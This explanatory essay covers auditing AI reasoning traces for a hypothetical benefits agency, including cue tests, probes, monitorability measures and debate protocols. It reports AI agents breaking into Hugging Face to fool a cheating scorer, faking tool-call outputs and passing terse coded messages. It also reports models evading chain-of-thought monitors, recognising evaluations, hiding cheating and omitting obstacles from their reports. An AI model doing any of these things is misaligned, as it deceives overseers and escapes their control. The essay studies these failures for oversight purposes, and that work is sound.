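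Press reports in September 2026 suggested that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, but according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI has confirmed that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the range of tasks it can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". A committee's report could rely on these admissions, but should describe the looped design as reported rather than established.

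For the benefits agency, the design may matter less than how difficult the files are. Even an ordinary transformer might not need written reasoning for an easy task such as comparing one income figure with a limit. If the company allows it, an expert could rerun 500 past files with the chain of thought switched off and compare the recommendations. If 490 stay the same, the model rarely needed the text to reach its recommendation. The text could still be accurate, but nobody should assume that the model made its decision there.

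A developer could also remove the visible reasoning altogether. Outsiders with regular access would notice, which is one reason Davies and Bearman treat access to traces as an early warning. The move to a looped design would be harder to spot because outsiders would still receive traces. Davies and Bearman therefore added design details to this indicator, but they rated the likelihood that developers would agree to disclose those details at only 2 out of 5.

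### Wording that people cannot follow

Written reasoning can also drift away from ordinary language. Davies and Bearman cite tests in which advanced models departed from standard English and used words in ways that looked unnatural to human readers. They also cite an OpenAI report of 20 October 2026 on misbehaving agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" there beside extracts from the agents' reasoning. They presume that OpenAI did this because readers would have struggled with the originals. Having both versions at least let readers see where the interpretation added something.

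They propose measuring this drift by scoring each trace from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), based on whether a person with the same language ability as the user could follow the reasoning without outside help. The scale covers only readability, so a wrong or insincere argument can still score 4. Developers would publish the average score for each type of task. Google DeepMind already reports legibility this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic use other measures.

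People can't score millions of traces, so a language model does the grading, and the developer has to calibrate it against human ratings. Davies and Bearman leave the calibration method open, but a reasonable procedure is simple:

1. Several people rate the same 200 traces without seeing the model's scores.
2. The developer compares the two sets of scores and corrects the grader's instructions where it was too generous or too harsh.
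3. The people and the grader then score a fresh set, because agreement on the first 200 could be a product of the corrections.

The raters should resemble the people who will use the traces, because an engineer may understand text that a tribunal member cannot. The developer should also report how often the raters disagreed with each other, since a grader cannot match the raters more closely than they match each other.

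An average score can hide the cases that matter most. If 90 traces score 4 and ten score 0, the average is 3.6, although ten claimants have a record that nobody can read. The agency should therefore report how many traces scored below 2. The proposed score also covers only tasks that the model solved. A tribunal is most interested in the files that the model got wrong, so the agency should score those separately.

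### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They studied about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents left for one another on an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

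The agents' reasoning helped explain behaviour that otherwise made little sense. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Many could not, because their assigned flaw did not allow it. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the string without breaking in, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that a scorer would also check their transcripts for cheating. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool this scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The traces also showed agents recognising that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks, which would have been hard to prove from a list of commands alone.

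The action records were less reliable than they looked. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had faked. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden program had substituted a different command. The fakes that METR found were small, obvious trials, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents made little apparent effort to alter their chains of thought. METR was unsure why, but suggested the reason may be that OpenAI tries not to train its models on that text. If so, the traces were good evidence partly because the agents did not expect anyone to grade them. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning during training can teach a model to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour.

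METR also tested whether its record was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR raised questions about how OpenAI had built the dataset, the company used a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many individual transcripts had gaps. The parliamentary committee in the invented case could do the same by drawing 100 letters at random from those that stopped someone's payments and asking the agency for the trace behind each.

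The material was also hard to read. One agent's first message on the board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", a request for help with a flaw whose output no other part of the program used. METR observed that other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, although the messages appeared to contain too little context. This is a good reason to check a model's legibility scores against human ratings. The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR spot-checked their work but could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

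The public saw much less than the investigators. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 raw extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 for intellectual property reasons, so the report paraphrases others in curly brackets and marks phrases whose meaning METR was unsure of. These paraphrases appear without the originals, unlike the interpretations OpenAI published in October, so readers have to trust METR's wording. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but METR stated that no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

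A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR praised OpenAI's openness but acknowledged that METR's wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced how it drafted the report. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In this inquiry, METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the other model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The inquiry's scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

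OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. This claim comes from the company that suffered the failure, and METR's inquiry did not assess safeguards. Either way, the agents' reasoning was on record during the attack, but no monitor was reading it.

### What the agency's contract should require

The invented agency can secure the records it needs by requiring them in its contract with the company. How long it should keep them depends mainly on how long people can challenge its decisions. If claimants have one year to appeal and a case can then take three years in the courts, the agency needs to keep most records for at least four years, as in this proposed schedule.

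| What to keep | For how long | Who may obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact input, raw chain of thought, recommendation, model version and settings | Four years, or until any appeal or inquiry ends | The tribunal and data-protection authority, and the claimant unless they uphold an objection |
| The log of tool calls and documents opened | The same | The claimant, the tribunal and auditors |
| The caseworker's decision, reasons and time spent on the file | The same | The claimant, the tribunal and the committee |
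| A working copy of every model version used | Four years after its last decision | Experts appointed by the tribunal or committee, at a secure site |
| A random sample of full records, including cases with no recommended stoppage | Ten years, with identifying details removed | The committee's statistician and the national audit office |

The working copy lets a tribunal's expert repeat the test on an altered file or recompute the activations. METR could not run the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it. A company is also likely to retire old versions for ordinary business reasons, so the contract must require it to keep them.

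The text itself costs almost nothing to store. A trace of 5,000 words takes about 30 kilobytes, so a million would fit in 30 gigabytes. Privacy is a better reason to limit how long the agency keeps the traces, because they repeat details of people's income and family life. European data-protection law requires the agency to delete personal data that it no longer needs, so the contract should state the purpose of each retention period.

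The action log should sit on a server that the model cannot write to, and preferably that the company cannot alter. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, discusses a proposal for computing providers to keep records for regulators, but notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring a training run. An audit office could hold the log instead. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, advises customers to preserve request numbers, tool calls and application records after its monitor blocks a task. The agency should preserve them for every file, because most wrongful stoppages will never trigger the monitor.

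If the company buys access to the model from another developer, it may receive only summaries of the model's reasoning, so the agency should ask for a raw trace from a test file before it signs the contract. The contract should require the company to label every summary and later explanation as such, supply the original with any plain-language version, and give notice before the developer changes what it discloses. It should also state how much of a trace a tribunal or committee may quote in public, so that the company cannot impose a limit once an inquiry has begun.

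## Testing whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Even if the agency saved the raw trace and the tribunal can read all of it, the model could have reached its recommendation in some other way. In the invented case, the trace might state that the claimant's monthly income exceeds the limit, when the recommendation actually depended on an old note in which an official called her "uncooperative". She would spend her appeal disputing an income figure while other people kept losing their payments because of similar notes. Reading the trace more carefully won't reveal an influence it leaves out, so someone has to experiment on the model.

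### Legible, faithful and monitorable reasoning

Stated reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if an observer can use it to predict what the system does. It can have one of these properties without the others.

- "Her deposits exceed the limit, so payments should stop" is legible. If the model was really responding to the official's note, the sentence is not faithful. If the model writes the same sentence whether or not a file contains such a note, it doesn't help anyone predict whom the note will harm.
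- "K4 dep emp, no arr, xs, halt" could be a faithful record of each step. But if neither a caseworker nor a monitor can decode the abbreviations, it is neither legible nor monitorable.
- Some traces might dissolve into disconnected phrases about "verification" that describe nothing the model computed. If an auditor found that nine in ten of these traces came before a wrongful stoppage, they would be a useful warning. They would be monitorable without being legible or faithful.

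Monitorability is enough for an agency that only wants to catch bad recommendations before they reach a claimant, but a tribunal needs faithfulness if it treats the trace as evidence of why the model recommended a stoppage.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) count a reasoning step as faithful only if the model's activations contain the step's content and that content helped cause the output. They define monitorability relative to a particular kind of monitor, which must beat a simple baseline on cases it has not seen before. A supplier's claim that its model "is monitorable" is therefore incomplete until the supplier names the monitor and the behaviour it can detect.

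### How a trace can mislead

A model can settle on an answer early and then write reasons for it. Those reasons may be correct, as when the claimant's income really is over the limit. The trace is still misleading because it omits the official's note, which could decide a later case in which the claimant's income is below the limit.

Written reasoning can also help a model compute an answer without describing the computation. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation, regardless of their content. It could therefore restate the benefit rules for 300 words while it adds up the claimant's deposits internally. Deleting those 300 words would make the answer worse, even though they show none of the addition.

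In a coded trace, ordinary words carry a second meaning that readers don't know about. For example, the choice of synonyms in a paragraph about the claimant's address might store the intermediate results of a calculation. Researchers call this steganography. Davies and Bearman found all three problems in the research literature and class them as failures of faithfulness, the middle link of their five-link chain.

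### Three tests of the match

The cue test checks whether a known influence shows up in the trace. A tester would follow these steps:

1. Run a set of past files through the model and record each recommendation.
2. Add to each file one piece of information that should make no difference, such as "A senior officer expects this claim to fail."
3. Run the files again and count the recommendations that change.
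4. Run the original files a second time without the cue, as a control for the model's ordinary variation between runs.
5. Read the traces behind the changed recommendations and count those that mention the cue as a reason.

This test covers only influences that someone thought to plant. A trace that mentions the senior officer may still omit the claimant's nationality. The model may also recognise an obviously planted sentence as a test and respond differently.

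A tester can check whether the model relies on its written reasoning by cutting or altering that reasoning. She takes a saved trace and either stops it halfway and makes the model answer at once, or changes a figure, such as the monthly wage from €1,900 to €900, and lets the model continue. If the recommendation stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part she removed or changed, which suggests that the reasoning was a justification after the fact. One innocent explanation is that the model may have gone back to the payslip and used the correct figure without commenting on it. If the recommendation changes, the text mattered, but perhaps only as support for a hidden computation. The test also can't reveal an influence that the trace never mentions.

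Auditors can check reasoning traces for coded content by paraphrasing them. A second model paraphrases the first half of each trace, and the audited model continues from that version. Suppose the audited model gets 90% of files right with its own wording and 70% with the paraphrase. The original wording may have carried information that readers couldn't see, or the paraphrase may have left out a detail such as a date, so people should check a sample of the paraphrased traces. A steady score doesn't prove that the trace shows the model's real reasoning. A code could survive if it depended on something the paraphrase preserved, such as the order of the points. An after-the-fact justification would also pass, since the answer never depended on it.

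### A cue test with invented numbers

Suppose the committee's statistician runs the cue test on 1,000 of the agency's files. The senior officer's supposed opinion changes 200 recommendations and appears in 60 of those 200 traces. The obvious reading is that the cue influenced all 200 cases, with the influence disclosed in 60 (30%) and undisclosed in 140.

In the control run, which omits the cue, 40 recommendations change. About 40 of the 200 changes would therefore probably have happened anyway, so the cue caused about 160. With samples of this size, the true figure could plausibly be from about 130 to 190.

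Nobody can tell which 160 of the 200 changes the cue caused, so the disclosure rate can only be given as a range. The rate is 37.5% (60 of 160) if all 60 mentions appear in changes the cue caused. It is 12.5% (20 of 160) if 40 of the mentions appear in chance changes, where the trace noted the officer's opinion but the opinion made no difference.

If the control had instead produced 190 changes, the cue would have caused only about ten, and the 140 silent traces would mostly be evidence that the model is inconsistent. Inconsistency would be a serious fault in a benefits system, but it would have little to do with faithfulness. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) published a filtering method that makes such estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by random variation. OpenAI also leaves out a cue-test result if fewer than 10% of the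 cases show a detectable effect.

A senior officer's opinion has no bearing on whether someone is entitled to benefits, yet it changed about one recommendation in six. That would be wrong even if every trace mentioned the opinion, so the committee should not let an argument about disclosure distract it from the 160 cases.

The claimant can have an expert run a smaller version of the test, putting her file through the model 20 times with the note that calls her "uncooperative" and 20 times without it. If the model recommends stopping her payments in 18 runs with the note and 3 without it, the note almost certainly influences the recommendation, whatever the trace contains.

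Both tests can run on the working copy of the model that the agency's contract should require. The statistician should choose the files and the cue herself and tell the company only afterwards, so that it can't train the model to mention the cue.

### From early warnings to measurement

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier papers as evidence that traces can mislead: Turpin and colleagues (2023), Lanham and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025). Together they found that a trace can leave out something that influenced the answer, justify a decision after the fact, or fail to mention that the model exploited a scoring flaw to get a high mark. Turpin's and Chen's teams both used cue tests. The models they studied are now old, so the rates they found are weak evidence about the system an agency would buy today, but they showed that a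 plausible trace needs testing.

Mayne and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from a study of 18 of the most capable models available. They argue that models' explanations of their own behaviour help an observer predict what they will do. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because an explanation can omit one influence and still improve predictions about most files. The result is more useful to the committee, which deals with thousands of cases, than to the claimant, who can't tell from an average whether her own trace is misleading.

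Korbak and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), recommended that developers invest in monitoring reasoning traces alongside other safety methods, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. Researchers needed a way to measure whether that opportunity was shrinking. Guan and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), score a monitor by multiplying the share of real problems it catches by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 problems and clears 90 of 100 innocent cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches every problem but clears no innocent cases, so it scores 0. One that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25.

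Their suite contains three kinds of test. The monitor must detect whether a planted cue changed the model's answer, identify which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. The researchers know the correct answer each time, so they can score the monitor without deciding whether the trace is faithful. They found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and that monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions.

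### Evidence for one property is not evidence for another

A developer might cite a good monitorability score as evidence that its model's traces are faithful. Li and colleagues tested that kind of inference in both directions. They first had an open-weight model, DeepSeek-14B, analyse pieces of code for security flaws. They found an activation pattern associated with identifying a flaw and suppressed it in 59 cases. The model's verdict changed in 15 of them, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that what the model wrote about flaws was connected to its answers.

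But the monitor, a jury of three language models that saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, did badly. It gave exactly the right grade to 42% of the analyses, whereas always choosing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had marked incorrect across the three models tested, the jury marked only four incorrect. An agency that uses one model to check another's reasoning should therefore test the checker on files with known errors.

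In the other experiment, Li and colleagues added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions, like the senior officer's opinion in the invented test. In a small set, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. But a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the experiment did not show that the trace had helped the monitor or that the trace was faithful.

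They propose that anyone making a claim about a model's reasoning should state which property they mean and which form of the reasoning they examined, then label each step of the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. A tribunal could ask a supplier to do this. For example, a supplier that tested only summaries would have to say it assumed the summaries match the raw traces.

### Training models to write more useful traces

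Anwar and colleagues treat monitorability as something that developers can train. Their method rewards a trace for being informative about the output that follows it. For a given prompt x, the model writes n traces, each followed by an output. The reward for trace z and its output o is

reward = (1 / length of o) × [log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, z′) over all n traces z′)].

Here p(o | x, z) is the probability that the model gives output o after prompt x and trace z. Suppose the output is the single token "stop". If its probability is 0.9 after its own trace and 0.5 on average across all the traces for that file, the reward is log 0.9 − log 0.5, or about 0.59. A trace vague enough to suit either recommendation would leave the probability at 0.5, and the reward would be zero. No monitor grades the text, so the training does not teach the model to evade a particular one. Training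 also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, since it could otherwise get the reward by inventing a private code.

They tried this on a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and conceal it. A monitor reading the traces caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The rate of cheating also fell, from 86.3% to 26.6%, so the training had changed the model's behaviour as well as its traces. In another experiment, they repaired a larger model whose traces had become less informative after it was trained to shorten them. The repair recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length.

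These results are promising, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. The reward also has a limit that matters to a tribunal, because a fluent justification ending in "so payments should stop" predicts the output very well even if the model had other grounds for it. Anwar and colleagues report that their training made the answer depend more on the reasoning, which helps, but a cue test would still be necessary.

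### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI used Guan's suite to test GPT-6 Astra and found a substantial decrease in monitorability from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The decrease came mostly from shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty. The gap between the models mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer traces.

The gap did not close in one set of health questions, where OpenAI added a patient's opinion as a cue. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of it. The invented claimant faces a very similar problem. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so an auditor who runs a cue test should read the final answer as well as the trace.

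OpenAI also measured controllability, the model's ability to change its chain of thought on request. It gave Astra ordinary test questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. One prompt asked a history question and told the model to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and the model still answered correctly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests, and OpenAI published those results alongside its own.

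| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about its reasoning that the model followed, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% | 16.1% | OpenAI |
| Instructions about its reasoning that the model followed, in AISI's test | 93% | 48% | AISI |
| Human working time of maths problems that the model solves half the time without written reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | AISI |

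GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, followed only 1.7% of the instructions in OpenAI's test at the same length. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI presented low controllability as encouraging, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The study behind that announcement found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, reduced controllability. Astra's controllability increased during this training, and OpenAI was still investigating why.

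A high score is evidence that a model has an ability, but it does not show that the model uses that ability to deceive anyone. In OpenAI's tests, models told to avoid detection sometimes succeeded. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice, made no claim about its overall monitorability, and warned that the maths figure might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also found that the user interface did not consistently supply summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. An agency that relies on these summaries should count how many it receives.

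According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the worrying results come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no evidence of steganography, so it believes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks simple enough to complete without written reasoning. It has promised not to accept a further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. The promise contains no figure for that limit, and a parliamentary committee could reasonably ask for one.

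*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's argument is circular, because key evidence of Astra's good behaviour comes from monitoring its reasoning, a method that has become less reliable. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, for example, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious problems for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's lower number could mean that it had fewer problems or that the monitor missed more of them. The objection is serious but doesn't refute the result, because OpenAI also found that Astra's actions alone gave a monitor more useful information than Sol's did. Another LessWrong commentary, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, considers the company's claims about steganography unjustified and suggests that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

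Some of the concern came from inside OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, a co-author of the 2025 paper on fragility, wrote that monitoring chains of thought "has no good substitute now", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. The three had raised concerns about monitorability, but OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't easily settle that dispute, but it is another reason for someone outside OpenAI to repeat its monitorability tests.

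The decline may extend beyond one model or company. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give models more control over their reasoning traces. The paper describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability but predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that, in some tests from the same research, models with more control over their traces were no better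 at evading a monitor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and that it showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. Both new models were also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (as thezvi), concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters, though he accepts that monitors which also see a model's actions can still catch some sabotage. His forecast goes further than a result from "some tests" can support.

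Nobody at the benefits agency is telling its model to evade a monitor, so the more likely problems there are short traces and plausible but incomplete reasons. These problems can get worse when the company installs a new version, so the agency should repeat the cue test after every update, before it relies on the new traces.

### Checking the model's internal values

An auditor with the model's weights can look for an influence without relying on the text. The usual tool is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in the model's activations. In the invented case, an expert could record the activations for 500 files that contain a hostile note from an official and 500 that don't, train a probe to tell them apart, and check it on new files. A successful probe would show only that the activations reflect the note's presence. To find out whether the note affected the recommendations,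 the expert would suppress the pattern while the model processed new files, then do the same with random patterns. If suppressing the note's pattern changed far more recommendations than suppressing the random ones, she would have evidence of the note's influence even if no trace mentioned it.

Clear results of this kind are still hard to obtain. Li and colleagues built probes to detect whether the model's reasoning contained particular steps, and the probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But programs that used only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected what the model had written rather than how it reached its answer. In the experiment with hints from an authority, seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the hints' effect, though Li and colleagues point out that one may still exist.

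Developers already use probes in monitoring. In OpenAI's system, probes first screen for suspicious patterns, then other models review the reasoning and actions, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their isolated test environment. OpenAI ran this test on its own system, and because it tested the whole system, the result doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

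Screening can tolerate mistakes because a person or another program rechecks whatever the probe flags. But probes are not yet reliable enough for a tribunal to use their results to decide someone's income. Their reliability may also depend on how the model was trained. Anwar and colleagues developed a training method that improved probes' predictions of unsafe behaviour, which suggests that other kinds of training could make activations less informative.

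If the agency runs a model with published weights, its own expert or the tribunal's can run the probe. With a commercial model, the developer has to grant access to the weights or run the probe itself. If the developer runs it, the tribunal's expert should supply the files, including some in which she has planted an influence shown to change the recommendation. If the probe misses those influences, its failure to find one in the claimant's file is not evidence that the file was free of them.

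## Having rival systems argue before a human judge

A tribunal that cannot examine a model's weights could give the claimant's file to a second AI system, ask it to attack the first system's argument, and judge the exchange. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this procedure, called debate, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge doesn't need to know whether either system's stated reasoning is faithful, because the opponent attacks the argument itself.

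The basic version has five rules:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by covering for its opponent.

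Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that her passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. She follows a single line of argument instead of seeing every point for and against each place, and each system steers that line towards the weakest part of the other's case.

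The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to make every statement fit the known facts, while the opponent needs to find only one that doesn't. If the claim holds, telling the truth is a system's best way to win. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting rather than as a general law.

Unlike in a trial, neither system in a debate has to defend an assigned side, and a system can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training. A developer runs many practice debates, rewards the winner of each, and later uses the trained system without an opponent. A tribunal would instead hold a debate about a live case, using systems it did not train.

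### Finding one wrong entry among 1,024

Suppose the agency's model in the invented case adds up 1,024 income entries from several years of the claimant's records and gets €61,400. A challenger system working for the tribunal gets €59,500. The tribunal member has no time to check every entry, so she adapts a method that Irving and colleagues describe for counting prime numbers.

1. The agency's system gives one subtotal for entries 1 to 512 and another for entries 513 to 1,024. The tribunal member checks that they add up to €61,400.
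2. The challenger names the half where its own subtotal differs, in this case entries 513 to 1,024.
3. The agency's system splits that half into entries 513 to 768 and 769 to 1,024, and the tribunal member checks the addition again.
4. They repeat this until one entry is left.

Each step halves the disputed part of the list, so ten steps reduce 1,024 entries to one. That is entry 700, a deposit of €1,900 in March. The agency's system counted it as income, and the challenger left it out as back pay. The tribunal member reads the letter about arrears and decides whether the benefit rules count such a payment. She has done ten additions and read one letter. A list of a million entries would have taken 20 steps.

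If the agency's total is wrong, at least one of its two subtotals must also be wrong, so an able challenger always has a false claim to pursue. If every entry is right, the challenger's objections lead to an entry that matches the documents, and the challenger loses. A wrong entry refutes the agency's total but doesn't prove the challenger's. The systems would have to swap roles to test the challenger's total.

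The method also needs evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues compare a debate without it to arguing about a coin toss when nobody reveals the coin. The tribunal should get the bank statement from the bank or the claimant, because the agency's copy may contain the mistake that started the dispute. If both systems make the same error, their totals will agree and they will have nothing to debate.

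### What the complexity result proves

Complexity theory classifies problems by the computing resources they require. P contains problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the question, for example with its square or cube. NP contains problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check that quickly when given a proof. PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves. Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

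A judge who hears one expert resembles a computer checking a problem in NP, because the expert may find the proof but the judge has to check it. An opponent extends what she can settle. With one statement from each side, the first system can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, there is an opening statement x such that, for every reply y from the opponent, the judge H accepts the first system's answer to question q. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play lets a judge limited to P decide any question in PSPACE. Similarly, an amateur who cannot evaluate a single professional move in Go can still count the score at the end.

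The theorem assumes flawless debaters and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy for human debate. Their original framework could also require an honest system to do an infeasible amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces versions in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which loses much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

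### Arguments that nobody can refute

The challenger in the income dispute can calculate every subtotal, but in an obfuscated argument neither system can find the faulty step, even though both may know that the conclusion is false. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it arose spontaneously in early experiments.

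Their example uses a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. Both systems can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest system claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts for each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these assertions is false. To show which, the honest system would have to factor the number, a task so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on its difficulty.

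A benefits dispute could take a similar form. Suppose the agency's system claims that the claimant has hidden earnings and supports this with 200 small inferences about transfers between relatives' accounts. The total implies that she worked 130 hours a week, so at least one inference is wrong, but the challenger can't tell which. If the rules require it to name one, it will probably pick a sound one and lose. A tribunal can reduce this danger by accepting evidence against the conclusion itself, such as the impossible hours, but many false conclusions are less obviously absurd.

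Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw. One system, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check directly. The prover earns a reward only if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward depends on the size of the error.

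Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can identify which one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true but maintains that one must be false, so it still rejects the conclusion. The prover will probably choose a true subclaim, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

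An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε. They calculate a ρ of 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do. A chain of ten inferences that must all hold has a ρ of 10, so a 3% chance of error in each inference could become a 30% chance of error in the conclusion.

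The protocol rejects a true argument if the prover can't find a stable way to present it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, but in a benefits dispute it matters which side the error harms. If the claimant's system were the prover, she could lose a sound case because it was hard to present stably. The tribunal should therefore make the agency's system the prover, which also fits the agency's duty to justify stopping her payments.

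The protection against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, so it is not guaranteed in any one claimant's case. The theoretical limit on the estimator's extra computing also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

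### What experiments have found

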